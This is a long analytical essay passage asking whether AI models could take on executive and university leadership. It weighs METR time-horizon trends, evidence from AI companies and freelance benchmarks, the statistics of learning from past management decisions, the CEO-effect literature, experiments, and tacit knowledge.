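| Horizon for management 100 times shorter | 16 minutes | 3.6 months | 46 months |

Because METR's trend is exponential, a much longer target delays the forecast date relatively little. An American university president serves an average of 5.9 years at 62.5 hours a week, or about 18,000 hours. The trend would reach that length in 34 months, only a year after reaching 2,000 hours.

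Several things have to be true before any of this applies to management, most obviously that time horizons keep growing. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning would by then take up a sizeable share of spending on compute, leaving less room to expand it quickly. METR's November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, so it shows no slowdown so far.

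The extrapolation also assumes that multiplying a task's length by a given factor adds the same difficulty at any length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by reanalysing data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range the assumption roughly held, which gives the extrapolation some support. But METR's measurements stop far short of 2,000 hours, and the relationship could change again before that point.

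It is also unclear whether a year of running a company is a 2,000-hour task. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Half the chief executives' activities that Mintzberg logged lasted less than nine minutes, but they can't be treated as separate nine-minute tasks because they depend on each other. For example, what the payroll company promises a partner in March limits the price it can charge in June. The relevant length is that of the longest chain of decisions that one person has to keep consistent, which neither Mintzberg nor METR measured. I would guess that it is nearer to a year than to nine minutes, but a company that delegates well could shorten it.

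Management would also have to follow the software trend. METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but the horizons themselves differ, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The models it tested also did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

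Finally, an owner would have to accept a model that succeeds half the time. Trying again does not always help. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model running a company might similarly get some kinds of decision wrong every time, and the board would not know in advance which ones.

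### Everyday work at AI companies

Some AI developers now publish figures on how well their models do the developers' own work, which is messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's research staff and the coding agents they use. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents' estimated success rate without human help rose.

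| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these numbers, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. This estimate is crude because each curve has only two points, but it suggests that the horizon for everyday research work is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. If the horizon kept doubling at that rate, it would take about four years to grow from 2.2 hours to 2,000.

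Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is far wider. At 80 per cent success, Naam compares an extrapolated METR horizon of 26.7 hours with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures and gets ratios of 133 and 177, which imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 12-minute figure is plausible, since the curve fitted above gives 16. But METR's own November measurement reached about 26.7 hours only at 50 per cent success. Much of Naam's ratio therefore comes from a forecast that was higher than what METR measured.

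Other factors could affect both comparisons. Staff choose what to hand to an agent, and they may hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Some of the work may be impossible for anyone. The kind of task also matters. OpenAI estimated success at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Programmers can test that code, so ease of checking does not fully explain where models do well.

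Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers work beyond software and research. It tests models on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often judges consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

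This is some of the best evidence for transfer, because freelance work is varied and much of it has no automatic test. The score is also closer to human level than it sounds. A second professional would also score below 100 per cent, since when two good freelancers do the same job, one often does it better.

Still, a freelance project starts after the client has made most of the decisions that a chief executive makes. The client has decided that the work is worth paying for, written the brief and gathered the files. The payroll company might hire a freelancer to design a website for the new market, but not to decide whether to enter it. The freelancer doesn't have to win over a sceptical board or keep staff from leaving. The judges score the website when it is finished, without waiting to see whether it brings in customers. Tests such as *CEO-BENCH*, in which a model's earlier choices affect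 the situations it faces later, are closer to the job.

### Learning on the job

A chief executive who remembered nothing from one week to the next would fail, however clever. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that models have a milder form of this problem. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still holds that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work. He says people who expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar jobs misunderstand what automating a job involves.

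The handicap comes from how developers deploy models, with weights that normally stay fixed once people start using them. An employee who mishandles a customer in January may handle the next one better in June, but a model with fixed weights will repeat the mistake unless someone includes a record of it in the model's input.

The best reply is that models use the records they are given rather well. A model can use anything in its context, the text available to it as it works, and can follow a new rule or pick up a pattern from examples there without changing its weights. It can also write notes and look them up later. Much of what a new chief executive has to learn would fit in such notes, such as which customers are unhappy, why the last product launch failed and who was promised what.

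The chief executives Porter and Nohria studied spent about 45 hours a week in meetings. At 150 spoken words a minute, that is about 400,000 words a week, or 540,000 tokens. A context of a million tokens would hold less than two weeks of meetings, and a year of them would fill it 27 times. The model would have to summarise heavily, so its memory would depend on how well it judged what would matter months later. Human executives forget most of their meetings too, so this is not a decisive objection.

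Notes may also be a poor substitute for practice. A person can read a good description of how to negotiate and remain a bad negotiator. Updating the model's weights as it works might fix this, but training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before (catastrophic forgetting). Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls this problem "totally curable" in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, which gives him a reason to be optimistic.

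Patel no longer thinks the handicap will last long. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he predicts that AI will automate AI research and that models will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He still thinks today's models lack some abilities, but he expects automated researchers to supply them.

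### Practice without a market

Tom Reed's "Goodhart Singularity" is an argument against that expectation. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. If automated researchers in a sealed data centre used benchmarks to improve their successors, the scores would rise, but the gains might not carry over to the outside world.

The argument assumes that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most kinds of work. Better learning methods can't make up for this, because in most cases the data doesn't exist. Simulations can't either, because researchers can't score a task they don't yet understand, and nobody knows in advance what people in a market will prefer. The data will therefore arrive only as people use models for work across the economy. Sutton similarly argues on the Sequoia podcast that the world is vastly more complex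 than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its understanding of the world.

The premise about preferences is right for the payroll company, since no simulation can reveal whether employers in the next country will like the product. But a newly hired chief executive doesn't know that either. A good one runs a small trial, talks to customers and stops early if sales are poor. The skill that has to transfer is finding such things out, and a model could practise that in many settings where the answers are known. Choosing the right trial and knowing when to give up on it may need practice in real markets, but people seem to learn both from quite few cases.

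Between March and October, OpenAI's agents doubled their success on two-to-four-hour tasks in the company's everyday work. This also counts against the strongest version of the argument, that models are only getting better at benchmarks. However, that work resembles the tasks on which developers train models, unlike selling payroll software abroad. Even if the argument is right, it implies a delay rather than a permanent barrier, because models could learn from the companies that use them and pool experience across many firms.

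### Tasks without an answer key

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they doubt that progress on verifiable tasks is a good guide to progress on other tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between models' performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they tested agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

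AI may improve faster at tasks that can be checked automatically, because reinforcement learning needs a score and automatic checks supply one easily. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that other tasks may not have sped up in the same way. A decision such as whether to close a statistics department is very hard to check automatically.

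METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. Models scored philosophical arguments, but less well than people did. They also designed new tests for AI models, which METR's researchers judged, and those results are hard to interpret. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also says that newer models are "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar may have been lower than usefulness. Either way, models improved within a year at a task that has no answer key.

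The gap between the two kinds of task can grow even as models improve at both, and how one measures it matters. Suppose the horizon for open-ended work is always a twelfth of the horizon for checkable work. The difference in hours then grows without limit as both horizons lengthen, but open-ended work stays 3.6 doublings behind, which is 13 months at METR's pace. For a company deciding when to trust a model with more responsibility, a constant 13-month lag would not be a huge gap.

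If open-ended work also improves more slowly, the lag grows. With doubling times of five months and 3.6 months, the ratio between the two horizons would rise from 12 to about 23 after one year and 43 after two. The rough figures from OpenAI fit this pattern, which favours Kapoor and colleagues, but they come from research work at a single company over seven months. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

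## What the outcomes of past decisions can teach

A decision that no test can check still has results. The payroll company eventually makes or loses money abroad, and a university that closed a department later has more or fewer students. Thousands of organisations have faced choices like these, and company accounts and public statistics record the results for many of them. If a developer could tell from those results which choices were good, it could use them to score a model's decisions, and the shortage of practice would matter less.

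The data claim's second premise is that a single result is weak evidence. A researcher can use a standard calculation to work out how many results they would need.

### How many companies it takes

Suppose entering a foreign market raises a company's yearly return to shareholders by 2 percentage points on average. Returns also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation σ of 30 points, a plausible figure for one company's shares. If a researcher compares n companies that entered with n similar ones that did not, the difference between the two average returns has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

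Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing one where there is none. For that, the true difference δ has to be 2.8 standard errors, which gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

With these figures, n is 16 × (30/2)², or 3,600 companies in each group.

Profits in company accounts are less noisy than share returns. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, report the spread of yearly return on assets (profit as a percentage of what a company owns) for about 1,400 American firms from 1993 to 2012. With their figures, the formula gives much smaller samples, again for a 2-point gain.

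| Measure of success | Standard deviation, in points | Companies needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder return (assumed) | 30 | 3,600 |
| Return on assets | 13.7 | 750 |
| Return on assets, without the best and worst 1% of results | 7.6 | 230 |
| The same, after removing lasting differences between firms, industries and chief executives | 5.7 | 130 |

The lower rows support the optimists, since collecting a few hundred comparable cases is conceivable. But the fall from 750 to 230 comes from ignoring 2 per cent of the results, which account for about two-thirds of the variance. Those are the years in which companies collapsed or made a fortune, which owners care about most. The figure in the last row also holds only if the researcher knows each firm's normal level of profit. In practice the researcher has to estimate it from a few earlier years, which adds noise.

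Each extra year of data on the same company adds less information than the first, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, found a correlation of about 0.69 between one year's operating return on assets and the next. With that correlation, nine years of data would cut the 3,600 only to about 1,550, compared with 400 if every year's result were independent.

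Universities are much scarcer than companies. *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities* (Goodall, 2009) counted 55 established research universities in the United Kingdom. If half of them closed a department and half didn't, a researcher could reliably detect only an effect of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. An effect that large would lift a typical university above more than three-quarters of its rivals, and few closures could do that. In practice, only a handful of the 55 would face a similar choice in the same decade.

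Judging one leader is even harder. The same chief executive would have to serve for 900 years before a 2-point gain in shareholder return was two standard errors above zero. It would take 32 years even with the least noisy measure in the table.

Sport is a useful comparison, because coaches have a clear goal and their teams play many games a year. Berry and Fowler simulated 10,000 versions of the National Football League in which all coaches were equally good, to see how often luck alone would produce a record as good as the best real one. Using only each coach's first four seasons, they could not show that any coach in the league's history was better than average. Paul Brown was the first to pass the test, after five seasons. A celebrated chief executive's record should likewise be compared with what the luckiest of many equally good executives would achieve.

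### How much leaders affect results

Most research on the subject is about how much an organisation's results depend on who leads it, which is a broader question than whether a particular decision paid off. If the results hardly depend on the leader, we can't learn much about leaders' decisions from them either.

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed about 500 top managers, each of whom had worked for at least two of some 600 large American firms. Because these managers moved, the researchers could check whether the same habits appeared at each firm, and so separate the manager's influence from the firm's, which is impossible when a manager stays at one firm. They first accounted for each firm's usual level, the year, and changing conditions such as the firm's size. They then measured how much more of the variation they could explain by knowing who the managers were.

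Knowing who the managers were raised the share of variation explained by more than four percentage points on average. The share rose from 72 to 77 per cent for return on assets, and from 25 to 36 per cent for the number of acquisitions. Return on assets was about 3 percentage points higher than usual under a manager ranked a quarter of the way from the top, and about 3 points lower under one ranked a quarter of the way from the bottom. Managers whose first firm did better than expected also tended to do better at their second, by about 0.3 points for each point at the first. This link disappeared when the researchers repeated the test as if each manager had joined the second firm three years earlier, so firms mostly changed after the manager arrived.

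Bertrand and Schoar say they were not estimating a causal effect. Boards don't choose managers at random, and a board that already wants to expand may hire someone known for buying companies.

A more basic doubt is that the method may attribute chance variation to chief executives. In 2014 Markus Fitza estimated that differences between chief executives accounted for 17.7 per cent of the variation in firms' return on assets. When he replaced every profit figure with a random number and repeated the analysis, it still attributed 13.3 per cent of the variation to chief executives, who could have had no effect on the random numbers.

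The reason is that luck never averages out completely over a short tenure. Each chief executive ends up with a slightly different average, and the method attributes the difference to the person. Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise with 20,348 yearly results from 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 firms. Adding the chief executives gives the model 2,228 extra averages to fit (3,627 minus 1,399). Dividing 2,228 by 20,348 gives 11 per cent, the same share that they found in random data.

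Quigley and Graffin argue that this flaw is easy to correct. A standard adjustment for the number of averages reduces the random figure to zero and leaves 13 per cent in the real data. A method designed for results grouped by person, firm and industry gives 22 per cent in the real data and 0.1 per cent in the random data. Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that the effect is almost indistinguishable from luck under more realistic assumptions about chance, whichever method one uses. The original test used independent random numbers, but a real firm's luck, such as a high oil price, can last for most of a chief executive's tenure.

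Berry and Fowler's method accounts for runs of luck by shuffling the order in which a firm's leaders served while keeping each leader's term intact. If leaders matter, the real order should fit the results better than the shuffled ones. For return on assets, it fitted slightly worse. With the real order, chief executives explained 13.6 per cent of the variation, compared with an average of 14.7 per cent with the shuffled orders. Of nine measures of what firms did and earned, only cash holdings showed a statistically significant effect. The same test found clear effects for coaches in baseball, basketball, hockey and American football, so it can detect leadership that makes a visible difference.

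Later work has also cast doubt on Bertrand and Schoar's own result. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to replicate it and found generally weaker effects. When they randomly assigned managers to firms where those managers had never worked, the results were generally as strong as with the real careers. However, Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, concluded that it is also unwarranted to claim that the CEO effect is nearly indistinguishable from chance.

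After two decades of work on much the same kind of data, specialists disagree about whether chief executives explain a fifth of the variation in profits or almost none. A model trained on company accounts would have to tell good decisions from bad ones, which should be harder than telling good leaders from bad ones. Leadership could matter even if chief executives explain almost none of the variation, because, as Berry and Fowler point out, firms may hire and motivate them so well that most perform about equally. An untrained model could still ruin a company that any of them would have run competently, and the records would contain few examples of how that happens.

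Studies that use chance health events give a clearer answer. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, used Danish records to study firms while their chief executives were in hospital. The study compares the same firm under the same chief executive at times when that person was more or less present, which avoids the problem of how boards choose chief executives. Its sample of 12,753 firms over 17 years is also large enough to satisfy the sample-size formula. The chief executives' absence significantly affected profitability and investment, especially at growing firms and those that depend heavily on skilled staff. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect.

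This study is the best evidence here that the job matters. But most of the firms were small or medium-sized, according to INSEAD (2020), Bennedsen's business school, and the founder of a thirty-person firm may be harder to replace than the head of a multinational. The study also measures what a firm loses when nobody is fully doing the job, not how much a better decision-maker would add.

*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) examines how share prices moved when chief executives died. The price movements suggest that chief executives are important and that many of them reduce the value of their firms. The movements also predicted changes in the firms' operating performance, so investors apparently knew which leaders were good before those changes appeared. Investors must have learned this from richer information than a few years of profits, which is encouraging for training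 a model that can read everything investors read.

### The evidence from universities

Few university heads die in office, so Goodall could not use deaths. She studied the 157 people who had led 55 universities over about twenty years. She counted how often other researchers had cited each leader's work, adjusting for differences in citation habits between disciplines. She measured the universities' performance by the British government's research assessments of 1992, 1996 and 2001, in which panels of academics graded every department.

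Universities whose heads had higher citation scores in the early 1990s had more top-rated departments in 2001. Ten extra points were associated with about four more such departments, or three after allowing for the university's income and the head's age and discipline. The ten universities that improved most had started with heads averaging 9.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the ten that improved least. The link between heads' scores and improvement was strong over the full nine years and also significant from 1992 to 1996, but not from 1996 to 2001.

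Goodall considers the nine-year comparison the most convincing, because heads need time to change an institution. By that standard, most American university presidents would have left before anyone could measure what they had achieved.

Goodall, McDowell and Singell (2015) later found a similar pattern among department heads. Their paper, *Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments*, covers 169 heads of economics departments at 58 American universities. A department's research output rose more after it appointed a highly cited head. They warn that their study can't establish causality as a randomised trial can.

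Even if the effect is causal, it is useful to the committee that hires the president but does not help a president choose between closing the statistics department and merging it with mathematics. Both studies also measure research, one of the few university activities that outsiders grade regularly. A head who let research decline to protect teaching would look like a failure in this data.

### Why the records mislead

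A larger archive would reduce the noise in these estimates, but it would not remove errors that push them all in the same direction. Archives of management decisions have at least three sources of such error.

Records contain only the result of the option a leader chose. Nobody can observe what would have happened at Nebraska–Lincoln if the regents had kept the statistics department. A researcher can compare it with a similar university that kept its own, but that university probably did so because its budget was healthier. The problem is worst for options that leaders always avoid. If payroll companies never enter countries with complicated tax rules, nobody can learn from records whether they are right to stay out.

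Failed firms also tend to drop out of the data. Suppose 100 payroll companies stay at home and earn 5 per cent a year, while 100 others enter a foreign market. Of the entrants, 40 earn 15 per cent and 60 lose so much that they close. A developer who gathers accounts only from companies still in business will find that entrants earn three times as much as the rest, and a model trained on those accounts will recommend entry even though most entrants close. Jerker Denrell described in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) how a risky practice that does nothing for average performance can look excellent among the survivors.

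Careful researchers have the same problem. Bertrand and Schoar's main sample includes only managers who lasted at least three years at each of two large firms, so it leaves out anyone whose first disaster ended their career. Developers could buy records of bankrupt companies, though a failing company often stops publishing accounts before it collapses.

Finally, leaders act on information that the data lacks. Imagine 200 payroll companies deciding whether to enter a foreign market. Half of them have a large customer who has privately promised to buy the product there. Entering adds 10 points to the return of a company with such a promise and takes 10 points from a company without one. The chief executives know about the promises, so 90 of the 100 companies with a promise enter, and only 10 of the 100 without one do.

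| | Companies that entered | Effect of entering on each |
|---|---|---|
| With a private promise | 90 | +10 points |
| Without one | 10 | −10 points |
| What the records show | 100 | +8 points on average |
| If all 200 had entered | 200 | 0 points on average |

A model trained on these records estimates that entering a foreign market adds 8 points. If every company then enters because of that estimate, the average gain is zero. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. The estimate can also be too low, for instance if chief executives enter foreign markets mainly when they privately know that sales at home are about to fall.

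Goodall checked whether strong universities simply attract famous scholars. If they did, good results in 1992 should predict highly cited heads in 2001, and they did not. But no check on past ratings can rule out that a scholar accepted a post after learning in the interview that the university was about to hire a dozen excellent professors.

### Judging a new policy from old records

A developer who has trained a model to run the payroll company may want to estimate how well it would do before giving it control. One method is to search the archive for companies whose managers did what the model would have done at every step, and average their results. This requires no theory of how markets work. The developer has to leave out companies whose managers chose differently at any step, because their results reflect a different policy.

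If past managers had a one-half chance of making the same choice as the model at each of 20 decisions, only (1/2)²⁰ of the records, or about one in a million, would match the model throughout. An archive of 1,000 companies would have roughly a 0.1 per cent chance of containing such a record. If it did, the whole estimate would depend on that one company's luck.

| Chance that past managers match the model at each choice | Match after 5 choices | After 20 | After 100 |
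|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 1 in a million | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

In the bottom row, a model that behaves almost exactly like past managers, departing from them in one choice out of a hundred, can learn from most of the archive. Old records are therefore a reasonable way to find small improvements on current practice. They are nearly useless for testing a bold strategy that few people have tried, which is where a board would most want a second opinion.

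Wang and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need a complete match because it reuses single steps from different records, but this works only if it can identify which situation it is in. It couldn't do that in the example of the private promises, where entering the market was followed by success at one company and failure at another, for a reason the file doesn't record.

### Running experiments

Randomised trials remove the problem of hidden reasons, because random assignment does not depend on a company's prospects. Such trials are rare in management. In one, reported in *Does Management Matter? Evidence from India* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues worked with 28 textile plants near Mumbai, belonging to 17 firms. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at the plants in the trial. They stayed four more months at randomly chosen plants to help introduce 38 practices, such as recording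 defects and keeping track of yarn. Productivity at those plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year.

The study could work with so few plants because the effect was large and the measurements were frequent. By the formula, detecting a 17-point effect with a 30-point standard deviation takes only 50 cases in each group, and weekly counts of output and defects are much less noisy than annual profits. When some of the same researchers returned about nine years later, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the comparison group.

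The trial gives a model learning to manage good evidence that some managerial knowledge is general, testable and quick to produce results. But it covers only the routine part of the job. The consultants already knew from other factories that the practices worked, and the trial did not test what the firms should make or where they should sell it. A university's board of regents would also not let a researcher choose at random which departments to close.

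Many large decisions contain smaller ones that a company can test. The payroll company could show half of its customers a new set-up guide and see whether more of them renew. To detect a rise in renewals from 80 to 82 per cent, it would need 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.02², or 6,400 customers in each group. A company with half a million customers can run such tests all year, but one with 2,000 would have to measure something that responds faster, such as how many customers finish setting up in the first week. A university can likewise randomise the reminders it sends to applicants.

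Such tests help least when choices depend on each other. A low price may work only with a small support team, which may in turn work only with a simple product. Ten yes-or-no choices have 1,024 combinations, and testing each choice separately can miss the best combination. Tests on existing customers also can't show what employers in another country want, and a month of data is too little to show whether a price rise slowly drives people away.

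### Learning from a single case

People do learn from events that happen once. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), the organisation theorists James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz describe how organisations study a rare event in great detail instead of reducing it to one score. Organisations also learn from what nearly happened, as airlines do from near-collisions, and from what might have happened under slightly different conditions.

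In Nebraska, for example, the regents' vote on delaying the closures was tied, so anyone learning from the case should treat "delayed" as almost as likely an outcome as "approved". The case also provides far more than one bit of information, because over the following years the university could see which students left, which grants moved elsewhere, and whether researchers managed without the statisticians. Each of these outcomes tests a different part of the administration's reasoning. This counts against any calculation, including the 3,600, that treats an organisation as a single number per year.

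Models that process a lot of text could be good at this kind of learning, and there is some evidence that text contains information missing from the accounts. *Contextualized CEO Effect* reports that, in recent attempts to predict the performance of firms outside the training data, knowing who the chief executive was helped very little. Adding written descriptions of chief executives and their firms increased the share of variation that such predictions explained by 3.54 percentage points. That gain is modest, and predicting a firm's performance is easier than working out what the firm should do.

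Single cases are hard to learn from because people can draw different lessons from the same one. If enrolment falls in 2028, the faculty can blame the closures and the administration can blame the delay in making them. March and colleagues acknowledge that organisations can agree on a wrong explanation. A model trained on such explanations would learn what people find persuasive, which may overlap only partly with what works.

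### Pooling the experience of many firms

The most ambitious reply is that AI could produce the missing data itself. Thousands of companies could use copies of one model as their chief executive and send the results back to the developer. Together, the copies would have more experience than any human chief executive has had. Within a year of the results coming in, 7,200 companies would provide a large enough sample to detect a 2-point gain.

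Pooling would also fix some of the biases. The developer could keep the records of firms that failed, and could store all the company information behind each of the model's decisions, including any private promises, because that information would be in the model's input. When the model rated two options about equally, it could choose between them at random with known odds.

Researchers already do something similar with people on a small scale. *Novel way to measure leadership skills via causal inference (and AI)?* (Stehlík, 2025) describes two studies in which Weidmann and colleagues repeatedly assigned managers to different teams at random. They controlled for each person's skill at the task and general intelligence to isolate the manager's contribution. Developers can copy a model as often as they like, so they could test it with far more teams than one person can lead.

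Owners would have to agree to all this. Many would refuse to share their plans with a system that also runs their rivals, and competition authorities might object even if the owners agreed. The companies would also affect each other. If the model sends 3,600 payroll companies into the same country, they will drive prices down, and the experiment will measure their results in a crowded market that none of them would have faced alone.

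For universities, the limit on what an AI can learn from past decisions is the number of institutions. Goodall and colleagues put the world total at more than 20,000, with about 300,000 academic departments. That is probably enough departments for an AI to learn how to run a department, if lessons from one country apply in another. For decisions about a whole research university under one country's laws and funding, it would still have only a few dozen cases to learn from.

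Pooling data across companies helps least when markets change, because adding companies does not make up for having few years of data. Suppose entering a foreign market is worth 2 points on average, but changes in exchange rates and technology raise or lower the benefit for all companies together each year, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each year then provides one reading of the benefit, however many companies take part. The average needs (2 × 5/2)², or 25, years of readings to be two standard errors above zero, and by then the first readings may describe a market that no longer exists. If the value of old cases halves every five years, even an unlimited archive is worth less than eight years of fresh cases.

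## Tacit knowledge and what records of work leave out

A model can learn from an archive of past decisions only what people recorded in it, and leaders may rely on a good deal that nobody recorded. The tacit-judgement claim starts with knowledge that leaders have not put, or cannot put, fully into words. These two kinds of knowledge present different obstacles for a developer, and philosophers and sociologists distinguished them long before anyone considered training a model to run a university.

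### Knowing more than one can tell

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face from a thousand others but can't explain how they do it. Polanyi added that the police could get some of this knowledge from witnesses by letting them choose noses, mouths and other features from a collection of pictures. So people may be able to communicate what they can't put into words if they have the right tools.

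Polanyi's earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), uses the example of a cyclist. A cyclist who starts to fall steers towards the side they are falling towards. Polanyi gave the rule that, for a given lean, the curvature of the turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it doesn't teach a beginner to ride, because a beginner has no time for the calculation while falling.

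In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, and argued that skill could never consist only of statements. People can choose and apply rules well or badly. If acting intelligently always meant consulting a rule first, they would need another rule for doing that well, and another for applying that one, and would never act. A handbook for university presidents might advise consulting the faculty early, but the president still has to judge how early and which faculty. Further advice would raise the same kind of question, so at some point the president has to rely on skill.

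Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disputed the distinction in *Knowing How* (2001). They argued that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way to ride one. But they allowed that people may grasp that fact only in a practical way, so a developer still could not get the skill from a written statement of the fact.

### Collins's three kinds

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, then a new type of laser. None of them succeeded using published articles alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Some of those people did not know which details of their own design mattered, such as how short certain wires had to be.

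In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge according to why it stays tacit:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is unsaid but sayable. People keep it secret, assume that everyone has it, or don't realise that it matters.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is in the body and brain, like the ability to balance on a bicycle.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, which depends on local conventions about who gives way. People pick it up by living among others who have it, and it changes as the community does.

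A chancellor deciding whether to close a statistics department would need some of each.

| What the chancellor knows | Kind | Could anyone write it down? |
|---|---|---|
| Which professors will resist, and which donors they will call | Relational | Yes, but few officials would put it in an email |
| That a particular dean goes quiet before voting no | Relational | Yes, if somebody thought to ask |
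| How to notice the pause, and the glance that went with it | Somatic | Not fully, though a video would show both |
| Whether silence in this senate counts as consent | Collective | Roughly, until the custom changes |
| How deep a cut the university will tolerate | Collective | No single person knows |

People at Nebraska learned the answer to the last of these questions only from the protests and votes that followed the chancellor's proposal. Before then, anyone could have recorded only a guess.

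Somatic knowledge is probably the smallest problem for AI. It is tacit because of how human bodies and brains work, and a machine can do the same task in a different way. An engineer can program a robot to balance a bicycle using equations that would not help a child learn to ride.

Collins expected machines to fail at collective knowledge, and in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) he argued that no computer would become fluent in a natural language unless it was fully embedded in human society. Language models have since become fluent by being trained on text, which is strong evidence against that prediction, because a language is about as collective as knowledge gets. But the models were trained on trillions of words, while the written record of one faculty senate's customs consists of some minutes, a few news stories and a lot of private email. A model can apparently learn a community's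 tacit knowledge if the community writes enough, but most organisations are small and outsiders can't read what they write.

### From rules to examples

For decades, tacit knowledge seemed to limit what computers could do, because a programmer had to specify every step of a task and people can't state the steps of tasks they perform tacitly. The economist David Autor called this difficulty "Polanyi's paradox" in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He used it to explain why computers had replaced many bookkeepers but few cleaners or managers. Bookkeepers follow rules that a programmer can write into software, whereas cleaning and managing require flexibility, common sense and judgement.

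The builders of expert systems had run into this problem themselves. An expert system was a program made of if-then rules, which its builders got by interviewing specialists. Some worked well. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s with about 500 rules, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a blind test on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists judged 65 per cent of its recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five Stanford faculty members.

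But getting the rules was slow, and the experts kept taking them back. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this work, described specialists who would state a rule and then admit that it stopped being true once you had seen enough patients, until their knowledge threatened to become "ten thousand special cases". He called extracting rules the bottleneck of the whole field. The rules also had to be kept up to date. XCON, which worked out the parts needed for customers' computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, grew to thousands of rules, and its maintainers had to change about half of them every year. It still saved the company a lot of money, but it dealt with computer parts, which come with the kind of specifications that a dean's work lacks.

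Machine learning removes the need to interview experts about how they do a task. Nobody has to explain how to recognise a face if a developer can collect a million labelled photographs and let training adjust the model's weights until it gives the right answers. Autor discussed this approach in 2014 and expected patchy results. He has since written that AI reverses Polanyi's paradox, because models now do things that nobody, including their developers, can explain.

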